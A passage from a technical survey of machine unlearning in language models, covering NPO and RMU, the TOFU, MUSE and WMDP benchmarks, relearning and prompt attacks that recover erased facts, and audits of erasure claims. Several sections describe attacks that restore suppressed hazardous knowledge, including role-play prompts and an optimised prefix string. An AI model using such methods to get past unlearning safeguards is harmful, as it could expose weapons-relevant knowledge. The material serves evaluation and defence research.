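total loss = forget loss + λ × retain loss

The retain loss is either the ordinary prediction loss on the retain set or a measure of how far the model's predictions on that set have moved from the original model's. Combining gradient ascent with the ordinary loss is called gradient difference.

Negative preference optimisation (NPO), which Zhang and colleagues introduced, weakens the push as the model forgets. Its loss is

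L_NPO = (2/β) × average over the forget set of log(1 + r^β), where r = π(y | x) / π_original(y | x)

The resulting updates are those of gradient ascent multiplied by 2r^β / (1 + r^β). At the start r is 1, so the multiplier is also 1 and the two methods are identical. With β = 1, once an answer has become 100 times less likely than it was, the multiplier is about 0.02, and that example barely changes the weights. As β approaches 0, NPO turns back into gradient ascent. Zhang and colleagues prove that NPO moves towards collapse exponentially more slowly than gradient ascent. It was also the first method to give reasonable results when removing half or more of a benchmark's data, whereas earlier methods struggled to remove a tenth.

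Both losses depend only on the probabilities of answers, so any change to the weights that lowers those probabilities will satisfy them, including one that leaves a fact stored but blocks its path to the output.

Representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU) works on the model's internal activity instead. The developer picks a layer and a random direction u, and minimises

L_RMU = average over forget text of ‖h(x) − c·u‖² + α × average over retain text of ‖h(x) − h_original(x)‖²

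Here h(x) is the layer's activity on the text x, and c is a fixed size. According to *Can Native Safety Travel?* (2026), the forget term redirects the activity on hazardous text, while the retain term keeps the activity on harmless text as it was. The later layers then receive something close to noise when the text is hazardous, which can make the output incoherent. In *Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (2025), Jang, Hossain and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions about hazardous biology to an RMU-treated version of Zephyr, a chat model with 7 billion weights. Only 40% of its answers were one of the four permitted letters.

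Ren and colleagues classify gradient ascent and NPO as methods meant to remove information, and RMU as a method meant to suppress it. They also discuss evidence that many methods of the first kind only suppress information.

### What TOFU, MUSE and WMDP measure

Retraining a large language model from scratch is too expensive to do just for comparison with an unlearned one. *TOFU* (Maini, Feng and colleagues, 2024) avoids this by using 200 fictitious authors, who could not have appeared in the model's original training data. GPT-4 wrote 20 questions and answers about each. The experimenter fine-tunes a model on all 200 authors and then applies an unlearning method to remove 2, 10 or 20 of them. The retrained model is another copy of the same starting model, fine-tuned only on the remaining authors, which takes little compute because only the fine-tuning is repeated.

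Maini and colleagues score each question with a truth ratio:

truth ratio = average probability of five wrong answers / probability of a reworded correct answer

They adjust each probability for the answer's length. They reword the correct answer because a model may have memorised its exact wording. The ratio is near 0 for a model that knows the fact and near 1 for one that has no idea.

The main score, forget quality, is the p-value of a Kolmogorov–Smirnov test comparing the unlearned model's truth ratios on the forget set with the retrained model's. The p-value is the chance of seeing a difference at least as large as the one observed if both sets of ratios came from the same distribution, so a score near 1 means the test found no difference. On the smallest task, which has only 40 questions, this is weak evidence that the distributions match, because the largest gap between the two cumulative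 distributions has to reach about 30 percentage points before the p-value falls below 0.05.

A second score, model utility, measures how well the model still works. It is the harmonic mean of nine numbers: the probability, the word overlap with the reference answer and the truth ratio, each measured on the remaining invented authors, on real authors and on general facts. One very low number therefore pulls down the whole score.

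MUSE, another benchmark from 2024, uses BBC news articles and the Harry Potter books. Its retrained model is a copy fine-tuned without the forget set. The tester checks whether the unlearned model can continue the forgotten passages word for word, whether it can answer questions about them, whether a membership test still recognises them, and whether its other knowledge has survived. Two further checks concern larger forget sets and repeated requests. The membership score is

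PrivLeak = 100 × (AUC on the unlearned model − AUC on the retrained model) / AUC on the retrained model

The best score is zero. A large negative score means that the model still predicts the forgotten text better than text it never trained on. A large positive score means that it predicts the forgotten text worse, which also reveals that someone deleted it.

The Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy (WMDP) consists of multiple-choice questions on knowledge that could help someone make biological or chemical weapons or attack computer systems. Models learn this knowledge from their original training data, so retraining one without it for comparison would be expensive. Testers instead check that the unlearned model scores near 25% on WMDP, the result of guessing among four options, and that its score on the general exam MMLU is unchanged. A retrained model would probably score above 25%, because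 general biology knowledge is enough to rule out some wrong answers. On the biology questions, Jang and colleagues measured 66.5% for Zephyr before unlearning and about 30% after unlearning with RMU.

On TOFU, the best recent methods look almost as good as retraining. In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026) ran six methods on a 3-billion-weight Llama 3.2 model. SimNPO is a simplified NPO, and AltPO also rewards plausible alternative answers. SPUL and ICUL add material to the prompt without changing the weights.

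| Method | Forget quality, 2 authors | 10 authors | 20 authors | Utility, 20 authors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NPO | 0.919 | 0.965 | 0.942 | 0.494 |
| SimNPO | 0.999 | 0.924 | 0.984 | 0.529 |
| AltPO | 0.919 | 0.988 | 0.994 | 0.495 |
| RMU | 0.765 | 0.466 | 0.581 | 0.496 |
| SPUL | 0.266 | 0.006 | 0.001 | 0.228 |
| ICUL | 0.405 | 0.088 | 0.006 | 0.445 |

The membership score was less flattering. With two authors removed, PrivLeak was 4 for SimNPO but 29 for NPO and −30 for RMU.

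Another way of scoring reverses part of the ranking. *BLADE* (2026) applied eight methods, again to a model of 3 billion weights, and had a language model rate from 0 to 2 how much the answers still revealed about the two forgotten authors. SimNPO did worst, with 1.8, while NPO scored 1.2 and the paper's own method 0.01. The two studies may have run SimNPO with different settings, but a forget quality of 0.999 does not guarantee that a model's answers have stopped leaking information.

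### What further training brings back

*PrivUn* (2026) points out that the TOFU, MUSE and WMDP benchmarks cover only attackers who observe a model's outputs. An attacker who has the weights can also train the model further. In 2024 Deeb and Roger trained unlearned models on some of the supposedly removed facts, then tested them on other removed facts that couldn't be guessed from the first ones. The models recovered 88% of their pre-unlearning accuracy.

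Later work found the same weakness. Feng, Xu and colleagues, in *Existing Large Language Model Unlearning Evaluations Are Inconclusive* (2025), cite a test in which RMU cut Zephyr's accuracy on the WMDP biology questions from 64.4% to 29.9%, and a little further training on the retain set raised it to 62.4%. In *LLM Unlearning Evaluation with TRIAGE* (2026), modest further training of a Llama 3.1 model with 8 billion weights restored 27 percentage points of accuracy after RMU and 30 after a variant of it.

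These experiments lacked a retrained model, so some of the gain could have come from the extra training itself. *Distance Is Not Enough* (Chen, Hsieh and colleagues, 2026) included a retrained model in its experiments on TOFU. It measured extraction strength, the share of an answer that a model can complete after seeing the beginning. If a model needs the first 15 tokens of a 20-token answer to produce the rest exactly, its extraction strength is 0.25. The table gives averages over the three forget set sizes for a model with 3 billion weights.

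| Model | Before further training | After training on retain data | After training on forget data | After training on both |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained | 0.06 | 0.07 | 0.09 | 0.08 |
| Gradient ascent | 0.12 | 0.33 | 0.22 | 0.50 |
| Gradient difference | 0.20 | 0.38 | 0.45 | 0.55 |
| NPO | 0.08 | 0.11 | 0.18 | 0.28 |
| RMU | 0.05 | 0.12 | 0.14 | 0.76 |

Before further training, RMU and NPO were about as hard to extract from as the retrained model. Afterwards both were easier to extract from than the retrained model, and RMU was the easiest. The retrained model gained only 0.02 from the same training, so nearly all of the difference must come from information that unlearning had left in the weights.

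Chen and colleagues explain part of this by where a method changes the weights. Further training can adjust a weight only if the training text activates the input to that weight, so an unlearning change survives training on retain data if it is in weights whose inputs only the forgotten text activates. Methods such as NPO spread small changes over all the weights. Chen and colleagues instead set about 3% of the weights in part of the network to zero, choosing those that matter more for the forget set. After training on both kinds of data, that model's extraction strength was 0.20, lower than NPO's. But its utility before the extra training was 0.56, compared with 0.66 for the retrained model.

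The survey *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (2026) offers another explanation, that NPO leaves the model at a sharp minimum of the loss, a narrow low point where a small change in the weights in the wrong direction is enough to undo the unlearning.

An unlearned model can relearn erased material quickly even if its outputs closely match a retrained model's. In *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues (2025) trained a model of 100 million weights on equal amounts of English and Korean, and a second model on the English alone to represent retraining. They then trained the bilingual model until its predictions matched the English-only model's almost exactly in both languages. When they next trained both models on Korean, the formerly bilingual one learned it much faster. Testing the models' outputs before that step would not have revealed this difference.

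### What prompts and probes recover

An attacker with only query access cannot retrain the model but can rephrase the question. Gupta and colleagues tested this on the two-author task. One language model wrote and rewrote prompts of eight kinds, such as role-play and sentence completion, for each of the 40 questions. Another scored how much of the correct answer each reply revealed, and a score above 0.2 counted as a successful attack.

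The attacks succeeded on 73% of attempts against NPO, 75% against SimNPO and AltPO, and 84% against RMU. They succeeded on 87.5% against the original model, before any unlearning. Translating the questions into seven other languages, without any other attack, produced leaks in only 3% of cases, although this test measured leakage differently.

The results would be stronger with a retrained model for comparison, since nobody knows how often the attacks would appear to succeed against a model that had never been trained on the authors. The judge sometimes counts inventions as leaks. A researcher checked ten replies by hand, and two of the seven that the judge had marked as leaks were plausible but wrong. In one, the model said an author's father was an architect, when he was a florist. Retrying failed attacks also gives the judge more chances to make this mistake. Even a correct reply may be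 a guess. In the paper's main example, a SimNPO model with a forget quality of 0.999 correctly named Kuwait City as the birthplace of an author called Basil Mahfouz Al-Kuwaiti, which someone could guess from his name. Other leaks are hard to explain as guesses. An NPO model, for example, reproduced word for word a 27-word sentence about how another author's parents had influenced his writing.

Jang and colleagues found less leakage for hazardous knowledge. Rewording WMDP biology questions made little difference to most of the eight methods they tested, including RMU. ELM was the exception, with accuracy rising from about 30% to 57.3% under one kind of rewording. Four of the resistant methods had also lowered the models' scores on a general exam, so some of their resistance may be general damage to the models. Rewording was also a weaker test than changing a model's internal activity. According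 to *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense*, one test of that kind brought accuracy on the biology questions back to 64.7%, against 64.4% before unlearning, without changing any weights.

A further kind of test looks for traces of the forget set in the model's activity while it processes text. Goel, Ritter and Gurevych (2026), in *Auditing Language Model Unlearning via Information Decomposition*, trained simple classifiers, called probes, to decide from this activity whether a TOFU question belonged to the forget set. One probe saw the original model's activity and the other the unlearned model's, and training pushed the two to give the same answers. What they could still predict together is information that survived unlearning. Goel and colleagues call it residual knowledge and measure it in bits:

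residual knowledge = uncertainty about membership − uncertainty that remains after the probes' predictions

For a Llama model with 8 billion weights, residual knowledge was 0.41 bits after gradient ascent, 0.32 after gradient difference, 0.26 after NPO, 0.14 after SimNPO and 0.08 after RMU, compared with 0.002 for the retrained model. If forgotten and other questions are equally common, 0.41 bits corresponds to a probe that is right about 86% of the time, 0.08 bits to about 67%, and 0.002 bits to 53%, which is barely better than chance. The measurements in bits are lower bounds, because a better probe might find more.

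The probes detect whether the model had seen a question, but they don't recover the answer. Even so, the models with more residual knowledge tended to be easier to attack. Residual knowledge had a correlation of 0.60 to 0.71 with the success of further training, depending on the model family, which was higher than the correlation for a membership inference test.

RMU is the exception, as it left the least residual knowledge in this study but the most recoverable text in Chen and colleagues' experiment. This makes a low reading hard to trust. A likely reason for the discrepancy is that RMU scrambles the activity that the probes examine but leaves much of the stored information in the weights, where further training can recover it.

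Goel and colleagues also use the probes as a filter that declines a question when both probes detect the forget set. On the RMU model this raised forget quality from 0.72 to 0.83. But the filter needs the original model's activity for every question, so a company that used it to meet an erasure request would have to keep running the model that still holds the data.

### When the test teaches the answers

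Feng and colleagues argue that many of these tests are inconclusive, because a test can add information to a model as well as reveal what is already there. They turned TOFU into multiple-choice questions and trained Phi-1.5, a small model released before TOFU existed, on questions about some of the authors in it. Its accuracy then rose on questions it had not seen. Since it could not have known anything about these people, it must have learned regularities in how the questions and answers were written. A tester who saw the same rise after training an unlearned model on the retain set would wrongly conclude that the forgotten facts had come back.

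Prompts can also contain answers. One published attack on WMDP searches for a 100-token string that, when placed before every question, makes an unlearned model answer correctly. The model's vocabulary has about 32,000 tokens, so the string can hold 100 × log₂ 32,000, or about 1,500 bits. Encoding the answers to 55% of 1,300 four-option questions, at 2 bits each, takes 1,430 bits. In principle, the string could contain all the answers that the attack recovered.

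To test the idea, Feng and colleagues trained a copy of a small Llama model on the exam questions and searched for a string that worked on this copy. When they put the string before the questions for the ordinary model, which had undergone neither that training nor unlearning, its accuracy rose from 39.9% to 53.8%. Such a string can therefore raise a score without reversing any unlearning. The result does not show that the string contained the answers, because a good prompt may also draw out knowledge that the ordinary model had but did not use.

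Test results also depend on the answer format. With the attack string, an unlearned model picked the right letter 53.9% of the time but wrote out the right answer only 26.3% of the time. In another test, Feng and colleagues looked for the shortest added text that would make a model answer correctly. When the model had to write the answer in full, such text tended to work more often on the NPO version of Zephyr than on the original, while RMU made the model harder to prompt on the biology and cybersecurity questions. A tester who used only one answer format could therefore report that a method had worked or failed depending on the format chosen. Further training also tends to restore knowledge faster when its text has the same format as the text used for unlearning, so a tester who does not know that format may underestimate what remains.

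Feng and colleagues recommend that testers state and limit how much information a test can put into a model, report results for several answer formats, and use memorisation tests as a strict check. If a model still reproduces a passage from a much shorter prompt, unlearning has failed, but passing this check proves little.

Comparing the unlearned model with a retrained one is the best protection against these errors. The retrained model benefits just as much from lucky guesses, regularities in the questions and answers hidden in the prompt, so any advantage the unlearned model still has must come from the forget set. In Chen and colleagues' experiment, the retrained model's gain of 0.02 estimates how much the extra training taught, and it is small compared with the gains of 0.20 for NPO and 0.70 for RMU. A fair version of Gupta and colleagues' prompt test would run the same attacks on a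 model fine-tuned without the data on the two authors. The original model's 87.5% shows how high the attack success rate can go, but not how low it would be after perfect unlearning.

The comparison has to avoid two other mistakes. The first is to credit a method with resisting relearning when it removed little and so has little to regain. Chen and colleagues added random noise to a 14-billion-weight model, and its accuracy on the WMDP cybersecurity questions fell slightly after further training. This could pass for resistance, but the noise had lowered that accuracy only from 58.3% to 56.2%, so there was little to regain. *Robust LLM Unlearning Against Relearning Attacks* (2026) therefore compares methods at points where they have reached the same accuracy on the forgotten material. The second mistake is to treat a model as secure because it relearns nothing, when unlearning may have ruined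 it.

### Unlearning followed by distillation

Lee and colleagues' bilingual experiment also included a third model, which started from random weights. They trained it to match the English-only model's predictions, as they had done with the bilingual model, and it then learned Korean about as slowly as the English-only model. The starting weights made the difference, which suggests that a developer can remedy the problem by unlearning first and then distilling the result into a randomly initialized network. This student network learns from the unlearned model's outputs on ordinary text, which do not show the suppressed knowledge.

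The approach greatly slowed relearning in models unlearned with gradient difference, RMU or a third method that pushes the model towards uniform guesses on the forget set. In some cases the student was close to a model trained without the unwanted data. However, how well the student does depends on the teacher. When the task was to forget multiplication and division, the RMU teacher kept only 62% accuracy on addition and subtraction, and its student resisted relearning less than the other students did.

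Training a student from scratch costs about as much as retraining, so Lee and colleagues developed a cheaper version called UNDO. It damages the unlearned model's weights before repairing them by distillation:

damaged weights = (1 − α) × unlearned weights + α × β × random noise

With α = 0 the weights don't change, and with α = β = 1 the network starts again from random weights. More damage makes the repair take longer but leaves the network more resistant to relearning. At its strongest setting, UNDO matched the robustness of a model trained from scratch on perfectly filtered data, using 60% to 80% of the computation. It needed labels for 0.01% of the original training text, while filtering requires labeling all of it.

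That success came on small models and artificial tasks. On WMDP, with a Gemma model of 2 billion weights, UNDO made relearning harder in every configuration, but the model scored about 5% lower on MMLU. Other methods reached a similar balance between resisting relearning and keeping general performance. Lee and colleagues suspect they trained the student too little, since the distillation text amounted to only 0.015% of the original corpus.

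### The comparison with retraining

The leakage figures for the first four rows are Chen and colleagues' extraction strengths on TOFU after further training on both kinds of data. The utility figures are from the same experiment, before that training.

| | Computation | Leakage after further training | Side effects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retraining | A full training run | 0.08 | Utility 0.66 |
| Gradient ascent | Brief fine-tuning | 0.50 | Utility 0.38; can collapse completely |
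| NPO | Brief fine-tuning | 0.28 | Utility 0.66 |
| RMU | Brief fine-tuning | 0.76 | Utility 0.66; may answer incoherently on the forgotten subject |
| Unlearning, then UNDO | 60–80% of a training run at the strongest setting | Close to a retrained model on small artificial tasks; higher on WMDP | About 5% lower on MMLU in the WMDP test |

Fast unlearning takes far less compute than retraining. In *Learning with Unlearning* (2026), retraining an image classifier for 100 classes took 701 seconds, while the quickest unlearning method took 8 and the paper's own took 60. The timings are rough because several jobs shared one processor. For language models the gap can be much wider, because retraining processes the whole corpus again, while the compute for fast unlearning grows with the size of the forget set.

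The utility scores can miss side effects that depend on what a user asks. *LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* describes unlearned models that gave worse answers to harmless questions containing words from the forget set. Those words acted like unintended backdoor triggers. If a company erased one person's records this way, the model might answer badly about other people who share her name.

If the developer found all the records to be removed, retraining without them guarantees that nothing in the weights came from those records. The fast methods, including distillation, have no proved bound like the one certified unlearning provides. A developer who uses them can offer only test results, and the membership test in the experiments described earlier missed leftover poison.

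## How can an outsider check that data were erased?

Suppose a woman asks a company to erase her records from a model, and the company says it has. The researchers in the previous section could check such a claim because they had trained a second model without the records. She has no such model, and a regulator has one only if somebody pays for another training run. Often, neither she nor the regulator has the weights of the company's model.

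### The same weights from different data

Having the weights would not settle the question either, according to Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*. Their argument runs as follows:

1. By a common definition, a model has unlearned a record if training without that record could have produced the model's weights.
2. Each training step moves the weights by the average of the changes that a small batch of examples calls for, and different batches can have the same average.
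3. A developer can therefore take a training run that used the record and look for substitutes for the batches that contained it, choosing batches without the record that move the weights almost identically.
4. The two runs end at the same weights, apart from small rounding differences between computers, which any checker has to tolerate.
5. By the definition, those weights have both learned and unlearned the record, so the weights alone cannot show which is true.

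For example, suppose a model has a single weight, and each step sets it to the average of the batch. A batch of 2 and 10 gives 6, and so does a batch of 5 and 7. Someone who sees only the 6 cannot tell whether the developer used the 10. Thudi and colleagues found such substitute batches for standard neural networks and datasets, to within a small error at each step. They conclude that erasure is a property of the procedure. An auditor could check only the developer's claim that it correctly ran an algorithm designed to remove the record.

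Such coincidences may be very rare unless someone looks for them. The adversary in the paper is a trainer who wants to appear to have unlearned data without changing the model. A developer training normally has no reason to search for matching batches and would almost never find a whole run of them by accident. The weights can therefore be strong evidence if the developer is honest, but an outsider in a dispute cannot assume that.

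The argument does not undermine exact or certified unlearning, because both are already defined in terms of procedures, and an auditor can test a procedure by running it many times.

### Testing a procedure with membership inference

In 2024, Jamie Hayes and colleagues proposed an early test of this kind, U-LiRA, which adapts the likelihood-ratio attack described earlier. The auditor trains one group of reference models on the record and then applies the unlearning method to them, and trains a second group without it. If the auditor can tell the groups apart, the unlearning left a trace.

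Naderloui, Yan and colleagues (2025), in *Rectifying Privacy and Efficacy Measurements in Machine Unlearning*, argue that U-LiRA and weaker tests underestimate what remains. Most evaluations choose the records to erase at random, and models barely memorise most records. The people at risk are those whose records are strongly memorised, so the researchers' framework, RULI, targets such records. After a method based on gradient ascent was used to erase these records, RULI still identified at least 20% of them on two image datasets, while wrongly flagging 1% of records the model had never seen. For seven-token sequences erased from a language model, it identified up to 54%.

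RULI also separates two questions that U-LiRA treats as nearly the same. An attacker wants to know whether a record was erased or was never in the training data, and can try to find out by querying the final model. An evaluator wants to know whether the model responds to the record as a retrained model would. Naderloui and colleagues found that querying the unlearned model is not enough to answer the evaluator's question, and they assign it to an honest developer who can also train models for comparison. An outsider could answer it only with the developer's training procedure and similar data.

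An auditor can convert the results of such a test into a lower bound on the ε in a certificate. Suppose a test flags 40% of unlearned models and 5% of retrained ones. If δ is negligible, the certificate requires

0.40 ≤ e^ε × 0.05

so e^ε is at least 8 and ε is at least ln 8, or about 2.1. This refutes a developer who claimed an ε of 1, for which the earlier calculation allows at most 14%.

The auditor also needs enough models, each from its own training run, to estimate the two rates precisely. If the figures came from 100 models of each kind, the true rates could plausibly be 30% and 11%, and the bound would drop to 0.99, too low to refute the claim. With 1,000 models of each kind, the bound is about 1.7.

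Passing the test would not confirm the claim. A test that does no better than guessing gives a lower bound of zero whatever the true ε is, and a better test might give a higher bound.

### An audit of certified and uncertified methods

Sarmasarkar, Koloskova and Koyejo (2026), in *Auditing of Unlearning Algorithms*, get more evidence from each training run by testing many records at once. For most methods, they set aside 4,500 images from CIFAR-100, a dataset of small pictures in 100 classes. In each run, they train a model on the remaining images plus a random half of the 4,500, then have the method unlearn that half. The auditor examines the unlearned model and guesses whether each of the 3,000 images it is surest about was in the erased half. If the method had worked perfectly, about 1,500 guesses would be right. The researchers convert any reliable excess into a lower bound on ε.

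The bound was about 80 for further training on the remaining images, and about the same for gradient ascent on the forget set. The highest bound, 142.5, was for a method that uses the curvature of the loss, much like the Newton step described earlier, and then adds noise. That method has a certificate, but the proof assumes a convex loss, which a neural network does not have. The researchers deliberately tested it without meeting this condition. A buyer who saw only the word "certified" would not know that the proof did not apply.

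By the paper's formula, a bound of 142.5 corresponds to roughly 70% correct guesses, so it does not mean that every erased image was easy to spot. The ε is so large because the guarantee covers the whole forget set of about 2,250 images, and moderate leaks from many images add up.

The methods whose proofs cover neural networks gave small bounds. For the noisy fine-tuning method of Koloskova and colleagues, the bound was about zero at every setting, even when the certified ε was 100,000, which is effectively no guarantee. Either the noise had removed far more than the certificate required, or the auditor was too weak to detect what was left. A simpler experiment suggests that the auditor's weakness is part of the explanation. On models with convex losses, where more exact calculations were possible, a mechanism certified at ε = 10 had a bound of only about 2.5.

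The results also depend on which data the researchers erase. Gradient ascent scored about 80 on the images but 0.17 on a small model trained on Shakespeare's plays, which suggests almost perfect erasure. An audit of a method on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of how it performs on another.

### Google's tests

Researchers at Google and the University of Cambridge tried comparing whole collections of models. Ribero, Schrab and Gretton (2026), in *Regularized f-Divergence Kernel Tests*, use a statistic called the hockey-stick divergence:

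HS = the largest value, over all sets S, of P[U ∈ S] − e^ε × P[R ∈ S]

U is the unlearned model and R is the retrained one. If HS is zero in both directions, the unlearned model meets the certificate with δ = 0. Otherwise, the larger of the two HS values is the smallest δ for which the inequality holds in both directions.

No one can check every set S, so the program uses some of the models to estimate the ratio of each kind of result's frequency among unlearned models to its frequency among retrained ones. It then counts how many of the other models give results with an estimated ratio of at least e^ε. If 30% of the unlearned models and 10% of the retrained ones do, the statistic at ε = 0.1 is 0.30 − 1.105 × 0.10, or about 0.19. To test whether chance could produce such a value, the program shuffles the labels "unlearned" and "retrained" many times and recalculates the statistic each time.

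The researchers trained small image classifiers on CIFAR-10 and erased ten randomly chosen training images. They produced 5,000 models for each procedure and split them into ten groups of 500 so they could run each test ten times. As a check, they included models retrained without the ten images but with slightly different settings. The table shows how many times out of ten each test reported a failure to unlearn.

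| Procedure | Hockey-stick, ε = 0 | Hockey-stick, ε = 0.1 | Three-sample test |
|---|---|---|---|
| More training on the remaining images | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Removing the units most active on the erased images | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Weakening the weights that matter most for the erased images | 10 | 1 | 10 |
| Training on random labels for the erased images | 10 | 0 | 0 |
| Retraining from scratch for half as long | 10 | 10 | 0 |
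| Retraining from scratch with larger batches | 10 | 4 | 0 |

The first test failed models that had never seen the ten images, because their training settings made them differ from the standard retrained models. *New framework for auditing machine unlearning* (Ribero, 2026) adds that unlearning that does not retrace the original training can never match retraining perfectly, so a sensitive enough test of this kind can always find a difference.

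To fix this, the researchers compare three groups of models using a different measure of distance. Unlearning fails their test only if the unlearned models are closer to the original models than to the retrained ones. Both kinds of honest retraining passed, and every approximate method except random labels failed. Ribero warns that the team used simplified versions of the unlearning methods, so the results do not show how the methods would rank as developers would use them.

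The three-sample test is too easy to pass. A model that had been moved 60% of the way from the original to the retrained one would pass, and a person who wants her data erased could reasonably object that 40% of the difference remains. The test also requires hundreds of original, unlearned and retrained models, far too many for a large language model.

### Audits that avoid retraining

In *Auditing Machine Unlearning: A Systematic Research on Whether Models Truly Forget*, Ye, Zhu and colleagues (2026) propose an audit that needs neither a retrained model nor a large set of reference models. The audit draws on proofs of ignorance, in which one party shows that it does not know something. They applied it to ten unlearning methods on six datasets. Methods that work by damaging the model's fit to the forget set did not truly unlearn and made the model worse. Methods based on the curvature of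 the loss also failed, including some with formal certificates. Sarmasarkar and colleagues' result suggests one likely reason: the models did not meet the assumptions behind the certificates.

Ye and colleagues found that further training on the remaining data can unlearn effectively, but the Google test rejected it every time, and Sarmasarkar and colleagues found that it left large traces. These audits may have measured different things, because a model can show no usable knowledge of a record even when a comparison of many models still reveals a slight influence. The three groups also used different procedures, and the amount of further training matters.

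Auditors of language models who have no retrained model for comparison must also decide what score counts as ignorance. In *Unlearning as Distribution Restoration*, Yang (2026) taught language models invented facts and tried fixed pass marks. One mark, meant to confirm that a model had kept its other knowledge, failed 41 of 45 models that had kept it by construction. Yang also made models that suppressed the forgotten answers only at the output, and 12 of 45 passed every query-based check. Yang concludes that such checks can screen the models that ordinary methods produce but cannot certify a model in general.

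In backdoor verification, a person marks some of her records with a private trigger and a wrong label before the company collects them, so that a model trained on them learns a small backdoor. She later asks the company to delete the records and tries the trigger. For example, the trigger might work 80% of the time on a model that still reflects her records and 10% of the time on one that doesn't. If she tries it on ten inputs and accuses the company when it works at least five times, she will wrongly accuse an honest company about 0.2% of the time and miss a company that did nothing about 0.6% of the time. She only needs to be able to query the model, but she has to plan ahead and poison the company's model, and her result covers only the marked records.

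### When the developer cheats

Most statistical audits test a procedure that the auditor runs, so they don't establish that the company applied it to the model it is selling. To show that it did, a company could hand over a log of its retraining, with the weights and the batch at each step. A checker would repeat the steps and confirm that no batch contained the deleted records. *Verifiable and Provably Secure Machine Unlearning* (2022) replaces this re-running with a cryptographic proof that the company ran the agreed steps.

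Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2024) showed in *Verification of Machine Unlearning is Fragile*, with proofs and experiments, that a dishonest developer can pass both backdoor verification and checks of retraining logs while keeping what the model learned from the deleted data. They consider the forgery of Thudi and colleagues unrealistic, but their own attacks also rely on the developer's freedom to choose the examples for each training step. The remaining data can contain examples that teach the model nearly the same thing as the deleted ones. A log may therefore be accurate and show no deleted record in any batch, even though the developer steered the run towards the old model. A developer might do this to save computation and keep the model accurate. *zkUnlearner* (2025) describes cryptographic proofs designed to resist forgery.

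A company can also honestly erase data from a model's weights but leave copies elsewhere. Many products built on language models keep notes and documents outside the model and insert them into its prompts. *K-Bench* (2026) tested agents that use such stores to carry out tasks, and found that a system could pass a check of its weights alone and still give out the same personal data. One model with 9 billion weights scored 0.992 out of 1 for leaking secrets from its context. Better unlearning would not have prevented this, so an auditor checking an erasure request has to test the product as well as the model.

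### What an audit gives away

An auditor who queries a model to check one person's erasure may learn about other people. Tang, Joshi and Kundu (2026), in *Behavioral Audit of Machine Unlearning Has a Privacy Cost*, prove this for models with a convex loss. They assume that the auditor follows the rules but tries to learn extra information, and that the developer may carry out only part of the promised update.

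The auditor needs answers that would differ between a full update and a partial one. Removing a group of records shifts the weights slightly in some direction, and so does the presence or absence of any one retained record. If the two directions overlap, a query that is sensitive to the first shift is also sensitive to the second. The researchers measure the overlap with a number κ, which also takes account of how strongly each record affects the model. For a large dataset and a fixed number of queries,

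advantage ≥ min(κ, 1) × (1 − miss rate − false-accusation rate)

The advantage is the rate at which the auditor correctly says that a retained record was in the training data, minus the rate at which it wrongly says so. For small deletion requests, κ was at least about 0.2 for the most exposed retained records. An audit that misses 5% of cheating developers and wrongly accuses 5% of honest ones would then give the auditor an advantage of at least 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.18. If the auditor had a 50% chance of being right about such a record before the audit, it would have at least a 59% chance after it.

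For most retained records the overlap was close to zero, so the privacy loss falls on a few people. The loss also shrinks as the number of erased records grows. The auditor could in principle choose queries that reveal nothing about the retained records, but would have to know those records to do so. The theorem therefore matters little for a regulator who may already inspect the corpus. Tang and colleagues saw the same tension between verification and privacy in neural networks trained on shopping records and on images, although the proof does not cover these networks.

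Comparing a model before and after unlearning has a similar drawback. *TAPE* (2025) uses the difference between the two versions to estimate how much information the company removed. *Textual Unlearning Gives a False Sense of Unlearning* reports that the same comparison can help an attacker work out what the company wanted a language model to forget. A company that publishes both versions would therefore make this evidence available to attackers.

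An attacker may not need the earlier version of the model. Tang and colleagues describe an attack that uses only the labels a model gives to look for signs that it has unlearned a record too little or too much. In a Stanford student project, Mou used 258 unlearned models to test whether someone could pick out the erased texts from a set of candidates. Attacks that used gradients, and therefore needed the weights, identified 99% of the erased texts. Attacks that only queried the model and measured its loss barely beat guessing. This suggests that publishing the weights of an unlearned model could reveal whose data it was meant to forget, though a single project is weak evidence of how general the effect is.

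A retrained model treats the erased record like any other text it never saw, so a user who queries it finds no such trace of the deletion. *Widen the Gap, Hide the Gap* (2026) reports that none of eleven methods tested on TOFU and MUSE did well on all four of forgetting, keeping other abilities, resisting membership inference and giving the user evidence of deletion. The paper proposes training the model to widen the gap between its scores on erased and retained text, which gives the user that evidence. A program then redraws some of the model's answers according to those scores, to keep the gap from revealing the deletion to others. With this addition, every method matched the retraining benchmark on evidence and leakage, but the models still fell short on their other abilities. The gap is evidence that the company acted on the request, but it does not establish that the weights no longer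 hold the data. Anyone who obtains the weights can also run them without the program that hides the gap.

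## What does access to the training corpus make possible?

The auditors in the previous section had to infer from a model's behaviour whether someone's data was used to train it. An auditor who also has the training corpus can read the data instead.

### Searching the text

To search a large corpus quickly, a program first builds an index. One kind, the suffix array, lists every position in the corpus, sorted alphabetically by the text that starts there. To find a phrase, the program compares it with the text at the middle of the list, discards the half that can't contain the phrase, and repeats. Searching 4.6 trillion positions this way takes about 42 steps.

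*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) uses such an index to link the answers of OLMo 2, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, to the model's complete training data of 3.2 billion documents. For each position in an answer, it finds the longest passage starting there that occurs word for word in the corpus. It keeps the longest and rarest passages, about 23 for a typical answer of 458 tokens, fetches up to ten documents for each, and ranks the documents by the words they share with the question and answer. The search takes about 4.5 seconds on one server with 64 processor cores and no GPUs.

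Searching the corpus for an exact string gives a definite answer, which no test of the weights can do. If a phone number is not in the index, no document in the corpus contains it in that form. The auditor still has to try other forms, such as the number with spaces, with dashes or with a country code. A match is less conclusive. Liu and colleagues warn that the matching document may not have caused the model's answer, since the model may have learned the same words elsewhere.

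Near-duplicate search finds copies with small changes. A common method breaks each document into overlapping runs of, for example, five words and measures the share of runs that two documents have in common. A passage of 100 words has 96 such runs. Changing one word in the middle alters five of them, so the two versions share 91 of 101 distinct runs, or 90%. If someone changes every fifth word, the versions share no runs, and the method does not detect the copy.

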